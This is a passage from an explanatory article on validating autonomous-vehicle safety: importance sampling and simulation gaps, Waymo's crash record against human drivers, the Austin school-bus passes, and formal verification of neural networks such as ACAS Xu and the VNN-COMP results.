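The method can go badly wrong if q undersamples some of the crashes. Suppose half of the car's crashes come from cut-ins, which the simulator now makes happen in 1% of drives, and half come from pedestrians stepping out, which it leaves as rare as before. In 10,000 drives, the chance of seeing no pedestrian crash is 99.5%. The estimate will then be about half the true rate, with a small error margin. If a pedestrian crash does occur, its weight of about 1, far larger than the others, will make the estimate about 100 times too high. The average over many such tests would be right, but almost every test would make the car look safer than it is. *Rare Event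 Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which uses importance sampling to estimate how often language models produce rare harmful outputs, calls this problem under-coverage.

Traffic makes the weights hard to control because a drive's weight is the product of the ratios for every decision by every simulated driver. At ten decisions a second, a ratio of only 1.1 per decision would multiply to nearly 14,000 after ten seconds.

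### The speed-up Feng and colleagues reported

Feng, Sun and colleagues published the best-known solution, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, in *Nature* in 2023. They built simulated traffic from recordings of real drivers and left nearly all of its behaviour unchanged. At selected moments, a neural network set the probability that the vehicle posing the greatest danger to the tested car would make a hostile manoeuvre. Most decisions were unchanged and so had a ratio of 1, which kept the weights manageable. The researchers trained the network only on moments when a crash was close, discarding more than 99% of the total.

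They also tested a real car on two test tracks, where it reacted to simulated traffic. The car was a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware.

| Setting | Ordinary tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30% | Tests needed with hostile manoeuvres | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m drives | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km drives | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
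| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the two-lane highway, the hostile traffic made crashes about 20,000 times more frequent but sped up testing only about 2,000 times. The difference is roughly the efficiency lost to uneven weights.

To check the method, Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million ordinary simulated drives, enough to produce about 37 crashes. The weighted results matched these on crash severity and the rates of different crash types, within the precision of the test. This is good evidence that the method gives the same results as ordinary simulation in less time. The track results are less certain, because nobody could run 25 million track tests for comparison, and 156 tests could easily miss a kind of crash that the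 network neglected.

The simulations varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, but not the weather. If the car's network misses pedestrians in snow, this test would not reveal it.

Liu's group, which overlaps with Feng's, now combines this method with the catalogue test. A car must first show basic competence in known situations, then drives in the partly hostile traffic so that assessors can estimate its crash rate. Both tests treat the car as a black box, so a company doesn't have to reveal its software.

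Another approach, subset simulation, divides the path to a rare crash into steps. If 1% of drives lead to a dangerously small gap, 1% of those to a near miss and 1% of the near misses to a crash, the crash rate is one in a million. Engineers can estimate the probability of each step from thousands of runs. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that consulted practitioners, reports that companies already use similar techniques. The practitioners' main concern was the number of variables needed to describe realistic traffic.

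### Whether simulated failures happen on the road

None of these methods corrects an unrealistic simulator. If simulated pedestrians always look before they step out and real ones sometimes don't, the simulated crash rate might be half the real one. Even ten billion runs would then give a very precise estimate that is still half the real rate.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. It distinguishes false alarms, when a car fails only in simulation, from false confidence, when it passes in simulation but fails in reality. A false alarm wastes engineers' time, while false confidence can lead a company to release a dangerous car.

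The most direct way to check a simulation is to repeat its tests with a real car. In an early example, Fremont, Kim and colleagues built a detailed digital copy of a Californian test track (*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2020). They simulated a car turning right as a pedestrian hesitated in the road, then repeated selected cases on the track with a dummy as the pedestrian. On the track, 62.5% of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were unsafe again, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were safe again.

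That makes the simulator useful for choosing which track tests to run. But about one in 15 of the cases that were safe in simulation was unsafe on the track, an error rate far too high to support a claim of one crash in a million drives. The selected cases weren't typical of ordinary driving, so the figure can't simply be applied to a simulated crash rate, and a different simulator might do better.

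Sensors seem to be a large part of the problem. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares real driving with pure simulation and with two set-ups that combine real and virtual elements. Of these, only mixed reality, which kept much of the complexity of real sensor data, reproduced the failures from real driving. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) considered perception particularly hard to test, and said that a simulator good enough for testing a planner may be unsuitable for testing perception.

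Researchers check simulated road users by comparing them with recorded ones. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes a common benchmark, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which simulates each recorded scene many times and compares the results with the recording on nine measures of behaviour, including speed and the gaps between vehicles. A high score is good evidence that the simulation is realistic in ordinary traffic, but weaker evidence that it is realistic in the moments before a crash, because the recordings contain few of them. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) describes a stricter standard, which also requires simulated traffic to match real rates of crashes and near misses.

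Few studies trace how a difference between simulator and road affects safety. Of the 235 studies in Lambertenghi and colleagues' review, 107 compared sensor data or perception, but only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions. Three covered sensors, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes together. Measuring safety outcomes matters because an obvious flaw in a simulated image may have no effect on how the car drives, while a small timing error may affect whether it brakes soon enough.

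### Simulators learned from recordings

In older simulators, engineers program the physics and draw the scenery. Many newer ones are world models, which are neural networks that learn from recordings to generate what a car's sensors would show after each action the car takes. Waymo's world model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, generates images and laser distance measurements, and can simulate encounters with a tornado or an elephant. Such encounters are useful for finding failures but little help in estimating a failure rate, because nobody knows how likely they are in real driving. Waymo also gives no figures in its announcement on how well its simulated results match real ones.

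A world model that produces realistic video may still simulate driving inaccurately. In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) point out that world models learn mostly from the actions that human drivers took. If the car under test does something drivers rarely do, the model has little data from which to predict what would follow. They compared two driving models, and the one with better-looking video was worse at following the car's driving commands. They suggest five levels of evidence for a world model, the highest being a measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes.

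*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that six versions of a driving model ranked the same in simulation as in tests with real vehicles, for both dangerous lane changes and late braking. The correlations were −0.88 and −0.84, presumably negative because better simulated scores went with fewer real incidents. With only six versions, though, the 95% interval for the strength of the first correlation is wide, from about 0.24 to 0.99. Developers can use a correct ranking to choose a version, but not to estimate how often that version will fail.

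*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) compares a planner's decisions on real images with its decisions on simulated versions of the same images. The planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of only 15 centimetres, and the planner made the same stop-or-go choice on 99% of images. It makes a new plan about twice a second, so if it disagreed equally often while driving, it would make about one different choice per minute. Most would probably be harmless, but the 99% average can't show whether the rest are concentrated in dangerous moments.

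### Correcting simulation with real drives

Developers can use a small number of real drives to correct a simulator's average error. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, simulate the same situations that a real car has driven through, along with many others. Their estimate is

real average + β × (average of the extra simulations − average of the matched simulations),

where β depends on how closely simulated results follow real ones. The matched drives remove the simulator's bias, and the extra simulations reduce the random error. If ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results and simulation is plentiful, the method needs only a share 1 − ρ² of the real drives that an ordinary estimate would. With a correlation of 0.9, 190 real drives are as informative as 1,000.

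Comparing simulated drives with real ones works well for quantities that can be measured on every drive, such as the smallest safety margin between the car and other traffic. Luo and colleagues leave rare, extreme outcomes to other methods. To measure how closely simulated deaths match real ones, developers would need data from real drives in which people died.

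## What robotaxi crash records have shown

Waymo is the only American robotaxi company that publishes detailed figures on its driverless mileage, so it is the only one whose crash rate outsiders can compare with that of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. That is enough to measure how often they are in crashes that injure people, but not yet enough to measure the rate of fatal crashes.

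### Three serious crashes instead of 58

Waymo counts a crash as serious if the police record a death or an incapacitating injury to anyone in it. Its cars had 0.01 serious crashes per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo reports this as a 95% reduction, or 55 fewer crashes. The unrounded reduction is 94.82%, so human drivers would have had 55 / 0.9482 = 58 serious crashes over the same distance, and Waymo had 3. Its city figures imply that two were in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

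| Kind of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance (estimate) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Injury in a crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% fewer |

A count as small as three could easily have been one or six by chance. If crashes occur independently and the average number over this distance is μ, the probability of exactly k crashes is given by the Poisson formula,

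e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!.

The 95% interval for μ runs from 0.62 to 8.77. If μ were any higher, the probability of three or fewer crashes would be below 2.5%. If it were any lower, the probability of three or more would be below 2.5%. Dividing both limits by 58 gives between 1% and 15% of the human rate, or 85% to 99% fewer serious crashes.

This treats the human rate as exact. The rate comes from billions of miles of driving, so chance adds little error, but the estimate of 58 could be wrong for other reasons. If the true figure were half that, Waymo would still have had 90% fewer serious crashes.

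The count of three serious crashes may also rise, because Waymo lists a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report. Earlier figures from Waymo imply that it already had three serious crashes by December 2025 and has recorded none in the latest 100 million miles, in which human drivers would have had about 20. Waymo may still lack police reports for some recent crashes. If three of those crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall to 90%.

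### How Waymo estimates the human rate

Waymo counts human drivers' crashes from police records and takes their mileage from state data for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its own cars have driven little.

It then counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. The human mileage total includes the miles of both cars in a collision, so both cars have to be counted. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's cars with the lower figure would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

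The next adjustment is for location, because crashes are more common in dense parts of a city. Write wᵢ for the share of Waymo's miles in area i, and hᵢ for the human crash rate there. The human rate for comparison is

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + ….

Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, human drivers with the same mix of driving would average 4.8. Without adjusting for location, a fleet with a rate of 2.8 would look no safer than human drivers, although it has 42% fewer injury crashes per mile than they would have in the same places.

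Many people don't report minor crashes to the police, whereas robotaxi companies have to report theirs to the federal government. Waymo therefore raises the human rate for injury crashes, using a national estimate that 32% go unreported. Without this adjustment, its 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rate for serious crashes, so if police records miss some of those, its 95% reduction is too low.

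Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, because its mileage data don't show it. None of its five cities gets much snow, so the record doesn't show how the cars would do in a northern winter. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. Insurance claims offer a partial substitute. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than all human-driven cars. Its newer vehicles therefore seem to explain little of the difference.

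A comparison with average drivers also can't settle whether a careful driver would have avoided a particular crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating one such case. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a Waymo travelling at 17 mph hit a nine-year-old who ran out between stopped cars near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked to 6 mph before the impact and that a person could not have stopped as fast. But a careful driver might have been going more slowly at that time and place. The speed limit was 25 mph, and a 15 mph zone had ended only 40 feet earlier.

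Finally, Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its car. Police records count human drivers' crashes in the same way, so the comparison is fair, but both counts leave out some harm. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo that took a wrong turn onto a freeway in October 2025 and stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV swerved around it into a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Neither vehicle touched the Waymo, so the crash isn't among the 183.

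### The insurance institute's count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 reports that companies had sent to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, up to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, and two that had no usable description. This left 736.

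Teoh and colleagues read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, rather than estimating how many crashes people fail to report. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars without a driver. Those cars had driven about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 such crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%.

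This judgement greatly affects the result. If the researchers had counted all 372 driverless Waymo crashes in their sample, however trivial, the rate would have been about 7.4 per million miles, or 83% higher than the human rate. If they had counted only the 25 clear cases, it would have been 88% lower than the human rate. They were cautious in including every "maybe", since the original reports mentioned police involvement in only 42% of them.

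The rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin (IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives 4%). The Austin figure comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles, so by the same Poisson calculation as before, the true rate there could have been anywhere from 87% lower than the human rate to almost four times as high.

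The institute's 68% and Waymo's 95% differ mostly because they count different crashes. The 68% includes crashes that damaged only property, while the 95% covers only the most serious ones. For injury crashes, the reductions are almost identical, at 81% by the institute's method and 82% by Waymo's, although the methods differ. Waymo counts every alleged injury and raises the human rate to match, so its rates for both robotaxis and human drivers are about two and a half times as high as the institute's.

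The two comparisons also use different areas. The institute compares Waymo with drivers across a whole urban area. For San Francisco, this includes Oakland and other surrounding places, although Waymo's cars at the time drove mostly within the city. Removing Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes makes the effect of this difference visible.

| Human injury crashes reported to police, per million miles | Waymo's estimate, weighted by location | Institute's estimate, whole urban area |
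|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Los Angeles | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Austin | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| San Francisco | 4.6 | 1.3 |

The close match in Phoenix and Los Angeles is reassuring because the two groups worked separately from public data. In San Francisco, the institute's human rate is probably too low for the streets where Waymo drove, so the 35% probably understates Waymo's advantage there. Waymo's San Francisco figure could instead be too high, which would matter because more than half of its 58 expected serious crashes come from that city. But even if human drivers' serious crashes there were fewer by the same factor of 3.6, the expected total would be about 35, and Waymo would have had 91% fewer.

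Another objection is that robotaxis often drive empty, so they carry fewer people who could get hurt. Of the 64 cars in the institute's count, 31 had nobody inside. Empty cars must account for part of the reduction in injuries. However, Waymo's airbags deploy even when the car is empty, and crashes in which an airbag deployed fell just as much as injury crashes.

Some critics also suspect that Waymo's cars brake so abruptly that people run into them. *Understanding AI* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or deployed an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The evidence comes largely from Waymo's own descriptions, and a few of these crashes may have followed needless braking. But rear-end crashes are common among human drivers too. Waymo reports 48% fewer injuries in such crashes than human drivers would have had. Teoh and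 colleagues found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymos 40% less often, although the uncertainty interval for that estimate just includes no difference.

A reduction of about 80% in injury crashes on city streets therefore seems well supported for Waymo, but it can't be assumed for its competitors. The institute identified 41 crashes involving driverless Cruise cars but couldn't calculate a crash rate because Cruise hadn't published its mileage. Cruise stopped driverless service in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. *Understanding AI* reports that Tesla removes the descriptions from its crash reports and that China publishes no crash data for its robotaxis.

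### What the record shows about deaths

At least two people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymos. According to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks robot accidents, a man died in San Francisco in January 2025 when a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph ran into stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo. *Understanding AI* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo turning into a car park, and the impact threw him into the path of another car. Both crashes fit Waymo's definition of a serious crash, so they are probably two of its three serious crashes. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of deaths, and there may be others.

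In the institute's data, human drivers were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, counting every vehicle involved. At that rate, they would have been in about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars were in two, but a driver with the average human rate would have about a 6% chance of being in two or fewer over that distance. The 95% interval for Waymo's fatal crash rate runs from 96% below the human rate to 20% above it.

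Even this comparison may overstate Waymo's safety. Crashes are more often fatal on fast roads, and nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the institute's study were on streets with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. On the streets where Waymo drives, human drivers might have had fewer than six fatal crashes. However, another vehicle ran into the Waymo in both known cases, and the comparison doesn't account for fault.

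Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths. Its total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths. If fatal crashes continued at the present rate, Waymo would have three after about 410 million miles, compared with about nine for human drivers over the same distance. That would be just enough to show that Waymo's rate is lower than the human average. Its cars drove about 50 million miles in three months in the spring of 2026, so they could reach 410 million miles in early 2027.

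For now, Waymo relies partly on simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they cover only crashes that human drivers had, and a robotaxi may also have fatal crashes of a kind that people rarely have.

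### The school buses in Austin

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stop for school buses in this situation.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the problem to an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and made it drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

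The first known case of a Waymo robotaxi illegally passing a school bus was on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation in October and noted that earlier cases were likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. On 24 November, NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked Waymo about 19 illegal passes that the Austin school district had documented (Topka 2025, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). In one of them, a student was still in the road.

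Five of the 19 incidents came after Waymo had told the district that updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while buses were picking up and dropping off children. In its letter, quoted by GovTech, it wrote that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused to suspend service. In December, however, Waymo filed a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix.

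The passes continued in 2026. On 12 January an empty Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a bus loading children. It then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, an employee the cars can consult in unclear situations, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports these preliminary findings but doesn't yet give a probable cause. Another pass followed on 14 January, beside a bus on a special-needs route, and Audacy reports one more on 25 March.

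The January case had a different immediate cause from the one in the recall. The software had stopped the car and requested help, and a remote assistant gave the wrong answer. A test of the driving software alone could have missed this, because whether the car passed the bus also depended on the assistant and what the assistant could see.

In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified took place after the fix, and mentions six passes of school buses in Atlanta. NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and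 had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is weak evidence that the passes have stopped, because schools close for the summer and, by Waymo's own account, the first known pass didn't lead to a citation.

### A good average and a broken rule

None of the known school bus passes caused a collision, so they don't affect Waymo's crash rates. In Austin, the company's figures through June 2026 show 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and no serious crashes, compared with the three or four that human drivers would have had. Someone who looked only at these numbers would have no reason to suspect a problem with school buses.

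None of the passes led to a collision, but there were too few to show how dangerous they were. The Austin school district had counted about two dozen by January 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), and Atlanta's schools recorded six more. By the 3/n rule, about 30 passes without a collision show only that the chance of hitting a child was below about 10% per pass. The real risk is probably much lower, because the cars can still detect and brake for people while passing a bus.

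Claims Journal also reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company is confident its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are. This could be true, since five human drivers passed the same bus on 12 January. To check the claim, evaluators would need to know how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars have met. If they had met 1,000 in Austin, 24 passes would be a failure rate of 2.4%, and if they had met 100,000, it would be 0.024%. Waymo hasn't published the number with its crash data.

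Waymo can also reasonably argue that suspending service during school-bus hours would lead to more injury crashes. In the spring of 2026, its cars drove about 58,000 miles a day in Austin. If a sixth of those miles fell within school-bus hours, a suspension would remove about 1.7 million miles over a 180-day school year. If people drove all those miles instead, Waymo's figures imply about five more injury crashes, most of them minor.

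But this argument assumes that the only choices are to stop all driving at those hours or to carry on as before. Waymo could have kept its cars off roads with bus stops at those hours, or made them wait until the stop arm retracted, whatever a remote assistant said. It did restrict freeway driving when its cars proved liable to enter closed construction zones on freeways, and it began to resume that driving in late June 2026, once it had a fix. Phil Koopman, a critic of the industry's safety practices, argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the December recall did not fully solve the school-bus problem, and the incidents since then support him.

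The crash record is therefore good evidence for keeping Waymo's cars on the road, but it doesn't justify leaving a known fault that the company could remove at little cost. Specific rules need their own tests, with failures counted per opportunity to break the rule instead of per mile. If a regulator wanted 95% confidence that Waymo's cars pass fewer than one stopped school bus in 1,000, the cars would have to encounter about 3,000 stopped buses without passing any. Those encounters would need to be typical of the ones the cars have in service, including cases where a car requests guidance from a remote assistant.

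## Proving properties of a neural network

To prove that a network does not fail on any input in a set, engineers first have to describe the set and the failure mathematically. This is fairly easy for a network whose inputs are a few distances and speeds, but much harder for one whose inputs are the pixels of a camera image.

### A proof small enough to do by hand

A neural network consists of units called neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to the total. The most common function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that can each be anything from 0 to 1. It has two neurons, and its output is

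y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Suppose an engineer has to prove that y is never more than 1.5. Testing can't prove this, because there are infinitely many pairs of inputs. The engineer can instead work out a range for each neuron's output. The difference x₁ − x₂ is between −1 and 1, so the first neuron's output is between 0 and 1. The same is true of the second neuron, so y is between 0 and 2.

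This method, interval bound propagation, is fast and its bounds are correct, but here they are too loose to prove the claim. A total of 2 would need both neurons to output 1 at once, and x₁ can't be both larger and smaller than x₂. The engineer can exclude that combination by splitting the inputs into two cases:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second neuron outputs 0, so y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
- If x₁ < x₂, the first neuron outputs 0, so y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1.

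Every input belongs to one of these cases, so y is never more than 1, and the claim is true.

Tighter bounds can make the split unnecessary. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Replacing each neuron with its line gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The lines bound both neurons in terms of the same x₁ and x₂, so the inputs cancel. Many leading verifiers calculate linear bounds like these layer by layer through the whole network.

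Linear bounds are sometimes too loose as well. If the second neuron is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) instead, the two lines add up to x₁ + 0.5, which can reach 1.5, although the true maximum of y is 1. To prove that y is at most 1.2, the engineer has to split the problem into cases again. When x₁ < x₂, the first neuron outputs 0 and the line for the second gives a bound of 1, which is enough. When x₁ ≥ x₂, the bound is still 1.5, so the engineer also has to split this case on whether x₁ + x₂ is above 1. If it is, y is 2x₁ − 1. Otherwise, y is x₁ − x₂. Neither can be more than 1.

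The general procedure is known as branch and bound:

1. Calculate bounds on the output for the whole input set, and stop if they prove the claim.
2. If they don't, search for an input that breaks the claim, and stop if there is one.
3. Otherwise, split the set in two and start again with each part.

### Why the cases multiply

A sound verifier never proves a false property, but one that only calculates bounds will leave some properties undecided. A complete verifier always reaches an answer given enough time. Branch and bound can be both sound and complete for ReLU networks, because the network is a linear formula once the sign of the input to every ReLU is fixed.

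Proving a property can take an enormous amount of time. If n neurons can each be on or off, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations. For 300 neurons, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Probably no verification method can be fast on every network. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) describes verification as NP-complete, which puts it in a large family of problems whose hardest cases take every known method exponentially long. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on test networks that each encode a logic puzzle. Every input represents a true-or-false choice, and the output can reach 1 only if some set of choices satisfies all of the puzzle's conditions. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle.

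Practical cases are often much easier than this. If the inputs can change only slightly, most neurons stay on or stay off for every allowed input, and the verifier has to consider both cases only for the few that can switch.

How the developers wrote the network also matters. A program called ReluSplitter makes a network harder to verify by rewriting it so that more of its neurons are uncertain, while the output for every input stays the same.

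### Advice for aircraft on a collision course

The best-known proofs about neural networks concern ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. An early version looked up its advice in a table of about 2 gigabytes. Researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table's advice in less than 3 megabytes.

Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the two aircraft's speeds. It scores five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

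In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a verifier that could prove properties of these networks. It starts by treating each neuron's input and output as separate variables, which leaves a set of linear equations and inequalities that standard methods can solve. It then repairs neurons whose output doesn't match their input, and splits a neuron into its "on" and "off" cases only if repairs keep failing.

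One of the properties covers two aircraft flying almost straight at each other:

- They are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart.
- The other aircraft is within about 3.4 degrees of dead ahead and heading almost directly towards this one.
- This aircraft is flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the other at 960 or more.

Reluplex proved that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score in such situations for the 42 networks that Katz and colleagues checked. It also found a counterexample to another property. After advising a weak left turn, a network was supposed to repeat that advice or report "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft was well above or below, but for at least one input it did neither.

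The proof of the head-on property rules out an absurd answer, but it doesn't show that the advice prevents collisions. At the speeds the property covers, the aircraft are closing at 1,940 feet per second or more and would meet in less than a second. If they were at the same height, no turn could separate them in time.

Verifiers have become much faster since then. Kaulen and colleagues describe a standard set of 186 checks covering ten properties on various networks. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2025 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per check, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* is now a worked example of such checks for users of the engineering software MATLAB.

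### How large a network verifiers can handle

The competition has taken place every year since 2020. Researchers submit networks and properties, and the organisers run every verifier on computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. A verifier solves a problem by proving the property or finding a valid counterexample.

The 2025 competition had 16 regular problem sets, which at least half of the participants had voted to include, and 9 extended ones. α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, won. According to Zhou and colleagues, it had won every year since 2021. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound, and runs on graphics processors. It solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular problems, or 95%, and the runner-up, NeuralSAT, solved 2,437.

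| Problem set (2025) | Parameters in each network | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photos, 100 classes) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet (small photos, 200 classes) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice (synthetic) | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
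| VGG16 (ImageNet photos) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and people often measure a network's size by how many it has. By that measure, α,β-CROWN did better on the largest network than on some of the smallest.

This is less surprising given how few inputs can vary in some of these properties. In the VGG16 set, some properties let only one of the 150,528 pixel values vary, so most neurons can't switch on or off. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, which a verifier can divide into small squares and check one at a time.

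The vision transformers were tiny versions of a type of network that dominates modern image recognition. The researchers cut them to two or three layers and replaced one of their standard operations to make them easier to verify. The two networks classified only about 60% of ordinary test photos correctly. Even with these simplifications, α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the problems unsolved.

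The solved shares also don't estimate how many everyday photos a verifier could handle. For the transformers and CIFAR-100, the researchers removed photos for which simple linear bounds were enough. They also removed most of the transformer photos for which they could easily find a counterexample.

α,β-CROWN won again in July 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that it solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%) in a regular track that had grown to 24 sets. On CIFAR-100 it solved 160 of 200, up from 129, which is a bigger improvement than luck in the choice of photos would normally produce.

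Vibecheck came a close second, with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Writing a verifier may therefore take less expertise than it used to, although this doesn't help with deciding what to verify.

SuperSimple, another newcomer, searches for counterexamples and calculates linear bounds but never splits, so its results show how much splitting contributes. It proved only 54 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties, but it found 1,007 counterexamples across the regular track, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN. An engineer who mainly wants to find faults can therefore get most of the benefit with little computation, because most of the computation goes into proving that no counterexample exists.

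### What a stable label is worth

The usual property for image classifiers, that small changes to a photo don't alter its label, is called local robustness. If a is a photo that the network labels correctly as class c, the input set D contains every image x for which

|xᵢ − aᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i,

and the property is that c has the highest score for every x in D. With ε = 2/255, each colour value can move by up to two of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. A photo of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, with about five possible levels for each, so D contains roughly 10²¹⁴⁷ digital images. No amount of testing could cover them.

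Yet D leaves out most of the changes a camera would see. If a pedestrian in a dark coat moves one pixel to the left against a white wall, some colour values will change by perhaps 200 steps, a hundred times what D allows. A proof about the first picture doesn't cover the second, even though a person would hardly notice the difference.

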